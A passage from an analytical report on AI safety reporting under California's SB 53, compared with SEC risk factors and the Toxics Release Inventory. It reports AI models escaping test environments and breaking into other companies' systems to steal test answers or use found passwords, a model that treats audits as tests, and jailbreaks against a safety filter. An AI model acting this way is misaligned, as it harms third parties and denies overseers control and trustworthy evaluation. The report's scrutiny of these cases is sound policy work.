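Google also published a shorter model card and a blog post, both dated 13 October. The post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), explained the company's approach for a general audience. Publishing at several lengths helps because few people will read 92 pages.

The two September reports were clearly more timely than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. OpenAI gave most customers a little time to read its report before they could use the model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations had access to GPT-6 Astra at first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

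Companies have also become more willing to name outside testers. Google's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro did not name the institutions that had tested the model. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI named the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, and explained what each had done. A named tester can contradict a company that misreports its findings. Naming testers has already led to at least one correction. The day after Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April, it amended its summary of work by Eleos AI Research to match the group's latest report.

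xAI's record illustrates the value of publishing a numerical limit. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August 2025, the company sorted severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, and linked its assessment to its risk framework. Because the framework still had its 50% limit on lying, outsiders could see that the later Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49% by Gallagher's account, was only just under it. A result so close to the limit deserves a question about how the company ran the test. Now that xAI has dropped the limit, a reader has nothing to compare such a score with.

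### Passages that recur

Google releases its smaller models so often that their model cards are a good place to look for recycled text. As of early November, Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, listed 27 cards published or updated in 2026. The successive cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash are dated 20 days apart.

Both cards open with the same 53-word notice, which explains what model cards are for and states that Google may update them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) had the same notice in February, apart from two hyphens. Repeating a general notice like this is harmless.

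Each card then describes its model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 model family", with improvements to its core reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses the same phrase, then mentions advances in software engineering and office-type work. Every sentence in the later card's notice and description repeats at least eight consecutive words from the earlier card, so its first 97 words have a stickiness score of 100%. But the later description does add information, including that Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

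References to other documents can be a bigger problem than repeated sentences. Google DeepMind's (2026) July card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for its known limitations and to the release announcement for its results. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a general-purpose model, and its limitations are unlikely to include everything that can go wrong when a model directs a machine. SB 53 may well not cover a robotics model like this. But a company could do the same for a model the law does cover, and produce a card that looks complete while containing almost no findings of its own.

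OpenAI's cards appear to contain a more careless kind of reuse. The security controls section of the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes measures to prevent theft of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "used to power ChatGPT agent". GPT-5.3-Codex is a different model, released about seven months after ChatGPT agent. Most likely, someone copied the passage from an older card and nobody updated it. If so, readers can't be sure that anyone checked whether the description was accurate for the new model.

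Promotional language also recurs. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its "most capable frontier model to date" in April and Fable 5.1 its "latest and most capable" model in September. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Such phrases are true of nearly every new flagship, so they add nothing to the release date. OpenAI's changelog for the Astra card goes further, calling a new product, dots, "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

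### New and unflattering findings

Anthropic's successive cards from June and September contain less copied text. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic introduced the idea of releasing one model in two forms and explained that it had done so because the model was so powerful. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, it kept the phrase "two configurations of" but rewrote most of the rest, treating the two forms as an established practice. Both cards include findings unfavourable to the company. Anthropic admitted in June that the model had regressed on self-harm, and it expressed more uncertainty in September after a series of incidents.

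Few people can compare two documents of this length. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews nearly every major model card, and in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* he writes that the cards now come so often that he concentrates on what has changed. His review still runs to about 4,500 words. A company could help even dedicated readers like him by listing the differences between one model's card and the next.

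Developers now list corrections to individual cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview had a changelog within a day, disclosing that one quotation attributed to the model had come from an older model. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic rewrote its description of the safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced models, because the safeguards had changed. It also recorded removing a footnote and the single word "further". OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment tests to the Astra card almost three weeks after release. SB 53 does not require such updates.

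The GPT-5.3-Codex card also contains findings that would not have been included for legal protection. OpenAI focused on its "safety reasoner", a second model that reads prompts and answers and blocks dangerous help with cyberattacks. In one exercise, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past the blocking on all six sample requests. They submitted 21, of which six worked fully. In another, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous material that the safety reasoner had failed to block, and found 132 confirmed examples. OpenAI concluded that the safety reasoner still needed strengthening but none of the jailbreaks was a reason to delay the release.

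Testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed their own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI also reported that, on deliberately hard examples, the safety reasoner caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but that only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous.

These figures are specific, unflattering and useful, but they need the caveats that OpenAI supplied. The testers used earlier models, and OpenAI changed the safety reasoner several times during the exercises and also changed its policy on what to block. A table that listed "six universal jailbreaks" for this model and "two" for a competitor's would mislead unless the testers had similar skill, time and access. OpenAI noted that the more skilled teams found jailbreaks faster.

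Even results from the same test can mislead. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking, an earlier model, scored noticeably lower than the others. OpenAI explained that the model had declined to answer 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A reader who saw only the scores might have thought that GPT-5.2 Thinking knew less biology. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that a cautious model does not appear less capable than it is. A common reporting format would need a rule for scoring refusals.

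The GPT-6 Astra card also discloses unfavorable findings. The Next Web took its headline from OpenAI's admission that the new model was better at hiding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter document published the same day, gives the Critical rating for cyberattacks in its second sentence. A company that wanted only to protect itself would hardly have put the rating so near the top.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

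The first dispute under SB 53 concerned the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and began within days of the model's release in February. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks only as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's defence was that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. It explained this in a note near the end of the card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the wording of the requirement was ambiguous.

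OpenAI had no robust test of this ability, called long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as the public benchmark TerminalBench. The Midas Project, which made the accusation, pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

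OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests or in internal experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found them unambiguous.

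The disagreement returned in July, when two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models had reportedly worked alone for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

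Experts also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that it left room for doubt. The definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. So a threshold that sounds precise can still leave readers unable to tell whether a real event has crossed it.

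The February dispute also shows that developers can have an incentive to disclose less. The Midas Project could make its case largely because OpenAI had written a frank note about its own wording. In the same section, OpenAI admitted that it reviewed internal use only after the fact, which was not adequate protection against the risks of using such a model internally. Since SB 53 has no good-faith exception for breaking a framework, a cautious lawyer reviewing the next card might well recommend leaving out such a note.

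### Deep Think and an earlier model's evaluations

On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's Frontier Safety Framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and an increase this large seems to qualify.

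The Midas Project made the same accusation. According to Gallagher's account for the group, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February with its own card. The Midas Project infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that users therefore had access to the new model for a week before Google published an evaluation of it.

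The inference is plausible but unproven, and a large improvement at abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But Google's second answer is unsatisfactory even if the first was correct, because nobody outside the company could read the additional evaluations. Under SB 53, each large developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, so Google had considerable freedom to decide whether the upgrade needed a new report.

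The EU code would have been somewhat clearer. The upgraded Deep Think would probably not have counted as "similarly safe" to Gemini 3 Pro, because its score had jumped so much. Google might still have had 15 extra business days to send its full report, so a week's delay would not necessarily have violated the code, though the public would not have seen the report anyway.

Meta handled a similar product, Muse Spark Contemplating, differently. It adds longer reasoning and several cooperating agents to Muse Spark, and Meta compares it to other companies' "deep think" modes. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses the mode separately for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control, and concludes that it stays within the same risk thresholds as the original. It is useful to know that a second assessment found no change, which Google, in its first answer,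 asked the public to assume. Meta has also promised to disclose in its reports where its evaluations fell short and how it closed the gaps.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had published its binding framework in May, promising to assess each new model in four risk categories. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the cards for these three releases assigned the model to any of the framework's risk tiers.

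OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It told Fortune that the binding document explains how the practices in its voluntary Preparedness Framework "align with specific regulatory requirements". So OpenAI seems to think an assessment under the voluntary document also satisfies the binding one.

This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks. The voluntary framework's Critical level and the binding framework's tier 3 have nearly the same definition, so anyone with both documents can work out where GPT-6 Astra belongs, though OpenAI could have stated it in one sentence.

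The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. The Astra card's alignment tests are relevant evidence, but a reader can't convert their scores into a tier. If OpenAI assigned a tier internally, SB 53 seems to require it to include the result in its transparency report. If it didn't, it is hard to explain how it followed its own framework. The omission is also odd because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment two months earlier.

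This dispute is easier to judge than the other two because anyone, even without technical expertise, can search a system card for a tier.

### Enforcement so far

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's transparency laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Neither Nolan's article nor Forlini's September report mentions a penalty or a formal finding. If a court counted one violation for each release, the three violations alleged in September could cost OpenAI at most $3 million, at $1 million each.

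The lack of a public case doesn't show that the companies complied, because investigations take time and the office may be looking at these disputes without saying so. Until it or a court explains how to read a framework, companies and critics will keep arguing about what the same words mean. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but that is separate from whether their public reports met Californian law.

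### What one year of reports cannot show

SB 53 took effect for all large developers on the same day, so there is no comparable group of companies it did not cover. The EU code had come out only months earlier, and most of the same companies had signed it. If reports improved in 2026, it would be very hard to separate the law's effect from the code's.

Detailed reporting also began before either could be enforced. OpenAI introduced its simulated-network hacking test with the o3 card in April 2025 and expanded it in the GPT-5 card that August. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro that described how the company had identified dangerous scenarios and admitted that its estimates of harm were "highly uncertain". The long cards of 2026 may simply continue this trend. Models also became much more capable during the year, so companies had more dangerous abilities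 to test and more incidents to explain.

The missing cards of early 2025 are the best reason to think the law might matter. Companies could then delay a report or decide that a model didn't need one, whereas a large developer that now releases a new frontier model without a report risks a fine. But Google had already improved before SB 53 took effect. Its index dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025, six weeks before the law began to apply.

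New York's and Illinois's laws will not provide a clean comparison when they take effect in 2027, because they cover the same companies. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold might be a better test, since only the larger ones must summarise their risk assessments, but there are probably too few frontier developers near the threshold. More practically, Wan and colleagues, or someone else, could score the same companies on the same safety-reporting questions each year. That would show whether disclosure was improving, though not why.

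## Risk factors in American annual reports

One year of frontier safety reports is too little to show how a legal duty changes what companies write. Most listed American companies have had to describe their risks every year since 2005, and researchers have analysed many thousands of these descriptions.

### The rule and its ban on generic risks

Listed American companies file an annual report called Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The 10-K describes the business, presents audited accounts and gives the managers' view of the results. The largest companies must file it within 60 days of the end of their financial year.

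Even before 2005, companies selling new shares had to list their main risks in a prospectus, the document investors can read before they buy. That year the SEC also required a "Risk Factors" section in the annual report, called the 10-K, and told companies to report material changes every quarter. The smallest companies are exempt. Auditors check the accounts but give no opinion on the risk factors.

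From the start, the rule required companies to describe their most significant risks in plain English and barred them from presenting risks that could apply to any business. Companies wrote boilerplate anyway, and liability law helps to explain why.

### How liability rewards some warnings and punishes others

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour", meaning protection from private lawsuits, for forecasts that turn out wrong. Suppose a fictional company, Harrow Labs, forecasts 30% revenue growth, but its revenue falls. Shareholders can't recover their losses if Harrow labelled the statement as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could prove it wrong. Harrow need not have named the factor that caused the fall. Even if it gave no warning, shareholders would have to prove that it knew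 the forecast was false.

An extra warning adds only a few lines to Harrow's annual report and might one day help Harrow win a lawsuit. A careful lawyer will therefore include every risk that anyone can think of and will seldom delete one.

Congress intended the word "meaningful" to exclude boilerplate, and courts have sometimes enforced this. In 2004 a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Baxter International, the company whose infusion-pump warning investors later missed. Baxter had issued cautionary statements with its forecasts, but the court noted that their wording had stayed the same while the risks changed. The court could not tell at that early stage whether Baxter had left out the most important risks. A company that never updates its warnings may therefore lose their legal protection.

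The safe harbour also covers only statements about the future. Harrow's warning that its models "could gain access to outside systems without permission" is fair as long as no model has done so. After a model has done so, the same sentence can mislead investors, because it presents a past event as a possibility.

Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. It had known since 2015 that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but for more than two years it told investors only that someone might misuse such data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a similar private lawsuit. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, and Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed.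 An appeals court allowed the main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Courts disagree about how far this principle extends. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a related case against Facebook, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Many companies now write that they "have experienced and may in the future experience" a problem. This wording is safer than "may" alone, but it can also become boilerplate because it is equally true after one trivial incident or a hundred serious ones.

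California's SB 53 exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith, whether or not the developer included warnings. A developer therefore has less reason to pad a transparency report with warnings than to pad a 10-K.

### From voluntary to mandatory risk factors

Before 2005 many companies voluntarily included risk factors in their annual reports, partly to strengthen their safe harbour. The SEC then made the practice mandatory, much as SB 53 did for system cards. In *Carrot or Stick?*, a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Karen Nelson and the law professor Adam Pritchard compared disclosures before and after the change. They grouped companies by their risk of shareholder lawsuits, then measured how many risk factors each company disclosed, how much the wording changed each year and how readable it was.

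While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit did better on all three measures than low-risk companies. The gap narrowed under the mandate as the low-risk companies improved. Supporters of mandatory safety reports hope for the same result, with improvement among companies that had little reason to disclose.

Nelson and Pritchard also tested how much the text revealed about the riskiness of a company's shares. Under the voluntary system, disclosures by companies at high risk of a lawsuit were significantly more informative than those of other companies. This difference disappeared under the mandate. This may be because a voluntary warning shows both the risk and that the company thought it worth mentioning. When every company has to list risks, the decision to mention one reveals much less.

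The parallel with AI is imperfect. In finance, the best voluntary reporters were the companies with the most to fear from shareholders, and the law gave them some protection if they warned of risks. AI developers that wrote detailed system cards before 2026 had no comparable legal protection, and probably cared more about their reputation among researchers and customers, a motive that a mandate doesn't remove. The study is therefore better evidence that weak reporters will improve than that frank ones will disclose less.

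In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), John Campbell and four co-authors tested whether the new sections reflected real risks. They sorted the words used in risk factors into financial risks, legal risks, tax risks, other risks that affect the whole market, and other risks specific to the company. They then compared the amount of text on each kind of risk with measures of the company's exposure to it.

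Riskier companies wrote longer risk factor sections, and a company that faced more of one kind of risk gave that kind a larger share of the section. Investors also appeared to use the information. The disclosures were related to how much the share price later moved, and they reduced the advantage that better-informed shareholders had over others. Campbell and his colleagues concluded that the evidence supported the SEC's decision to require the disclosures.

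Their evidence comes from the first few years of the mandate, when companies had to write much of the text from scratch. It also concerns the quantity of disclosure. A company that faces many lawsuits can write many pages about legal risk without saying which lawsuit could ruin it.

### Longer and more generic reports

Dyer and colleagues found that the median 10-K annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Boilerplate, repetition from year to year and redundancy within a report increased, while specificity and readability fell.

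To find out why, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found in the reports, three accounted for virtually all the extra length: fair value (estimating what assets are worth at market prices), internal controls and risk factors. New requirements from the SEC and accounting standard-setters explained most of the growth.

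This is strong evidence that disclosure rules can produce long, generic documents. But it doesn't show that companies became vaguer about subjects they already covered. Suppose a report had 23,000 words, of which 20% were boilerplate, and new rules added 27,000 words, of which 40% were boilerplate. The share for the whole report would be

(0.20 × 23,000 + 0.40 × 27,000) ÷ 50,000 = 31%

The share rises by 11 percentage points even though the original report is unchanged. Dyer and colleagues found that the same three topics also played a major part in the other trends, so added text probably explains some of the apparent decline. System cards could show the same pattern if developers add a generic legal section to a technical report whose quality has not changed.

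Hope and colleagues measured how specific risk factors were by counting names, dates, percentages and similar items. When a 10-K's risk factors were more specific, the stock market reacted more strongly to the filing, and financial analysts were better able to assess the company's underlying risk. These findings are correlations, and a company with important news may both write more specifically and see its share price move more, though the researchers controlled for many other differences.

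The market's response to risk factors seems to have weakened over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang, 2019) compares filings from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. It forecasts what each company would normally disclose and examines how investors responded to the unexpected part. Share, option and bond prices responded before the crisis, but less strongly afterwards. The paper relates the decline to growing concern about lawsuits, which encourages companies to list risks whether or not they are important.

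### Repetitive reports that still contain news

*Lazy Prices*, by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), complicates that conclusion. They compared American annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from a year earlier, and ranked companies by how similar the two reports were. They then calculated the return on a hypothetical portfolio that bought shares in the companies that had changed their text least and bet against those that had changed it most.

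A portfolio based on changes to companies' risk factors alone earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) more than its exposure to ordinary market risks would explain. That figure is the top of the study's range, before trading costs, and comparisons of whole reports gave much smaller returns. Most of the changes were negative in tone, and changes also predicted lower profits and bankruptcies.

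Share prices hardly moved when the companies filed the reports, but fell over the following months as the bad news became public in other ways.

A document can be almost entirely boilerplate and still contain important news. If only eight of a section's 400 sentences are new since last year, a reader who compares the two versions has only those eight to read, even though the section would look nearly worthless by any measure of repetition. The 392 repeated sentences help by showing that the company had not previously thought the eight necessary.

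Both Hope and colleagues and Beatty and colleagues judge disclosures by how the market responds to them. If investors overlook new sentences, a weak response may mean either that the text is empty or that nobody has read it carefully. Beatty and colleagues' result fits either explanation, because longer sections leave more room for padding and make readers more likely to give up.

Unlike an investor who spots a change in a 10-K, a researcher who spots one in a system card usually can't make money from it. The SEC also keeps every filing in a free public database, so nobody has to ask a company for last year's version. SB 53 created no such archive, and Zhu found that Anthropic had removed old versions of its compliance framework from its website.

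### Comment letters and the 2020 rule

The SEC's staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If a passage is vague, they ask the company in a comment letter to explain or rewrite it. The company replies, and the SEC publishes the correspondence after the review ends.

These letters can influence companies that never receive one. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker, 2018) found that companies without a letter revised their risk factors more in the next year if the SEC had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. These companies also wrote more about their own circumstances. A regulator with a small staff can therefore improve many reports by writing to a few companies, if the others can read the letters. The AI Office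 could probably achieve something similar by publishing its questions about Model Reports with the confidential details removed.

The SEC tried a broader remedy in 2020, after noting research that risk-factor sections had grown by more than 50% in words from 2006 to 2014, compared with about 10% for the rest of the 10-K. It made four changes:

| Before | Since November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose the "most significant" risks | They disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important |
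| Each risk needs its own subheading | Companies must also group related risks under headings |
| No summary | A summary of at most two pages if the section exceeds 15 pages |
| Companies must not present risks that apply to any business | They may, but should put them at the end under "General Risk Factors" |

The last change was a concession, because the SEC had banned generic risks for 15 years without getting rid of them. It told companies to put these risks under a "general" heading, where readers could skip them. That should help readers a little, although a company can avoid the heading by adding a few words about its own business to a standard warning.

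The evidence on the rule's effects is limited. Companies first applied it to reports written during the pandemic, when nearly all of them had new risks to describe, so a simple comparison of lengths before and after is weak evidence of its effect. There is also no strong reason to expect shorter sections, because a company that exceeds 15 pages only has to write a summary, which costs much less than losing a lawsuit over a missing warning.

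In January 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, invited public comments on a wider reform of Regulation S-K, the rulebook that contains the risk-factor requirement. His stated aim is to focus filings on material information. Shorter rules could reduce generic text, but companies will still have an incentive to add warnings unless the liability rules also change.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its system cards

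Anthropic became subject to these rules in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must follow the same rule on risk factors as a 10-K. Anthropic has therefore described the dangers of its models to investors in the prospectus and to people concerned with safety in its system cards.

The 2020 rule has not prevented very long risk factor sections. The one in Anthropic's IPO filing is more than 90 pages long and would take nearly five hours to read at an ordinary speed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

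The liability rules help explain the length. The 1995 safe harbour does not apply to a company's first sale of shares to the public, though courts give some protection to forecasts that come with good warnings. A company is liable for a material error in this kind of filing even if the error was honest. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have their own reason to check the text. Nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable liability for its system card.

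Both kinds of document include the risk that a model will act harmfully in ways its developer did not intend. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The table compares Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Mills and by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, with the company's safety documents.

| | Prospectus | Safety documents |
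|---|---|---|
| The incidents | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems; in one case a model used a password it had found, changed settings and accessed personal information | The summary of the Fable 5.1 card refers to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" |
| The models' conduct | No evidence that they pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight | Biased reasoning and recklessness, more serious than in earlier system cards |
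| Likelihood of catastrophe | AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks | "Low", raised from "very low" |
| Ability to detect the problem | "May decline" as models get better at concealing their objectives | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
| Cost of a catastrophe | Possibly more than the whole insurance industry could cover | Outside the main argument, which concerns how likely harm is |

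The prospectus avoids Facebook's mistake by reporting the break-ins as events that have happened. It describes them more plainly than the system card's summary, whose readers might not guess that "model behavior" included taking control of another company's system.

The reasons for the behaviour appear only in a separate assessment of the incidents, where Anthropic explains that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This explanation is compatible with the reassurance in the prospectus that the models pursued only their assigned tasks, but it is more worrying, because it means a model can do serious damage without having any goal of its own. Anthropic also gave METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks.

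The most useful information in the system card is that Anthropic changed its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It raised the estimate on 1 September, citing the uncertainty that the incidents had created, and kept it at "low" three weeks later in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The passages that Mills and Nolan quote from the prospectus contain no such estimate. Risk factors normally leave it out because the SEC's staff have long told companies to omit language that plays down a risk, such as "but we consider this unlikely".

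The prospectus sounds more alarming than the system card but commits Anthropic to less, because nobody can disprove a statement that a model "could" cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which sets out the full argument behind the system card's estimate, makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. One is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report gives separate reasons for that claim and lists four ways in which the overall assessment might be wrong, so an expert can accept one step of the argument and reject another.

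Readers could easily misread even these estimates. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That doesn't contradict the system card's estimate of "low", because Amodei's figure concerns AI in general, whereas the card concerns harm from particular models Anthropic has already built. But a reader who saw both estimates without that explanation might reasonably think Anthropic was telling two audiences different things.

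Reviewers disagree about whether the prospectus is frank. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it downplays the danger quite a lot, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. They are probably judging it by different standards, since it is extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses but rather bland compared with what Anthropic writes for researchers. Mowshowitz also describes such filings as "mostly repetitious boilerplate", but insists that some parts deserve attention.

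Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose only harm that matters to investors. That includes a catastrophe, which would ruin the company as well as hurt the public, but not a small amount of harm that a model does to very many people, none of whom can sue.

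The prospectus contains some disclosures that a system card normally wouldn't. Anthropic acknowledges that competition may make models advance faster than the company can develop and validate safety measures. The warning about insurance implies that people harmed in a catastrophe might not be fully compensated. A regulator that read only technical reports could miss both points.

Financial filings also have clear rules about updates. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) links to the original document and to an amended version that Anthropic filed a week later with third-quarter results. Readers can compare the two line by line to see whether any of the model risks changed along with the revenue.

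The warning that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline" is worth watching in later versions. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, included figures on a closely related problem. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, criticises the card for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

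That criticism is fair, and readers could make it only because Anthropic published the percentages. If Anthropic comes to believe that its ability to measure alignment has already declined, it will also have a legal reason to revise the prospectus, because the prospectus would then be using "may" for something that had happened.

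## The toxics inventory and the environmental impact statement

Risk factors are prose, which is hard to compare even when a regulator prescribes the headings. Under one American environmental law, factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory, on the same form every year, how many pounds of each listed chemical they released. Another requires a federal agency to finish a long narrative, the environmental impact statement, before it approves a project such as a railway.

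### A form that counts pounds

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A smaller leak in West Virginia soon afterwards put 150 people in hospital, and in 1986 Congress passed the law that created the toxics inventory.

A facility in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds of it. Some chemicals that persist in the environment have lower thresholds. For each chemical over the threshold, the facility normally reports on Form R how much it released to air, water and land, and how much it recycled, burned for energy or treated.

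Some facilities may file the much shorter Form A, which certifies that they are exempt from reporting the details. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let more facilities use it, to reduce companies' paperwork. *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised the change, and Congress reversed it in 2009.

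The EPA puts the toxics inventory's results in a public database. The *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* gives every quantity in pounds except for dioxins, which facilities report in grams. Anyone can add up the figures for a company's factories, rank the polluters in a county or compare one year with the next without reading anything the companies wrote.

The inventory is slow, however. According to the EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, facilities must report by 1 July of the following year, so a factory that released a chemical in January 2023 had until July 2024 to report it. The EPA published the full dataset that October and its analysis in August 2025. This delay is tolerable for factories, which often run for decades. But Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in about three months, so an annual inventory of AI models would mostly describe models that people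 had stopped using.

### Share prices and falling totals

The EPA's first figures, published in 1989, covered about 22,000 facilities and 6 billion pounds of toxic substances, according to Beierle, in *Environmental Information Disclosure*. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that print journalists were more likely to write about a company's releases if its figures were high. Hamilton also found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out, after adjusting for the movement of the whole market.

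Investors took months to react to changes in the wording of annual reports, according to Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen. Numbers in a common unit may be easier to use. But the inventory was also new in 1989 and newspapers covered it, so its format can't fully explain how investors responded to it.

The EPA says reported releases then fell by 54% over the 25 years to 2023, while the American economy grew by 75%. Releases rose towards the end of that period, from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, but were still 21% lower than a decade earlier, according to *EPA*, a news report on the latest analysis (Borst, 2025).

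Disclosure's contribution to the decline is much less clear. In an early 1990s survey, facilities most often cited regulatory compliance and employee health as reasons for cutting releases. Stavins and Miller's final project report, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, found that chlorine plants that had to report to the inventory were no more likely than others to switch to cleaner technology.

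### Reductions that exist only on paper

Facilities estimate their own releases, and the EPA audits only a few facilities each year. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reported emissions with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations.

They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

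log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

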